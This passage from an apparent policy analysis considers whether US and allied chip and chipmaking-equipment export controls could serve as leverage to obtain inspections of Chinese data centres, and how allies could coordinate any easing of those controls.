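Others would answer that China should get relief only in exchange for something specific. Washington has not always followed this rule. It relaxed its H20 restriction in 2025 in exchange for rare earths, and it can hardly use that concession again to obtain inspections of Chinese data centres. Belfield argues that keeping the controls preserves their value for later agreements. He adds that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations replace them so quickly, so a country needs continuing access to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a supplier can keep its leverage after the first delivery.

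Chips look like weaker leverage than Belfield supposed in 2024, because China has since limited imports of a chip that the US was willing to sell. Chatham House argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and that they are not the best source of leverage. China might want HBM and chipmaking equipment more, because they would help it make its own processors. But these are also the goods that would strengthen China most if the deal failed.

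Washington also shares this leverage with its allies. If American negotiators offered Beijing an ASML machine in return for inspections, the Dutch government would be giving up a control it had made sacrifices to maintain, and would reasonably expect to help set the terms. An ally might also relax its controls early if it expected them to be traded away. If Japan believed that Lam would be allowed to sell etching machines to China in 2028, Tokyo Electron would have a strong reason to press for licences in 2027, before its American competitor returned.

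The partners could reduce that temptation by agreeing that any future easing of equipment controls would begin on the same day for every supplier. An ally would then gain less by waiting for Washington to ease its controls first or by trying to ease its own before Washington did. The rule would have to include American firms, and it would work only if the allies believed that Washington would not make another exception for those firms.
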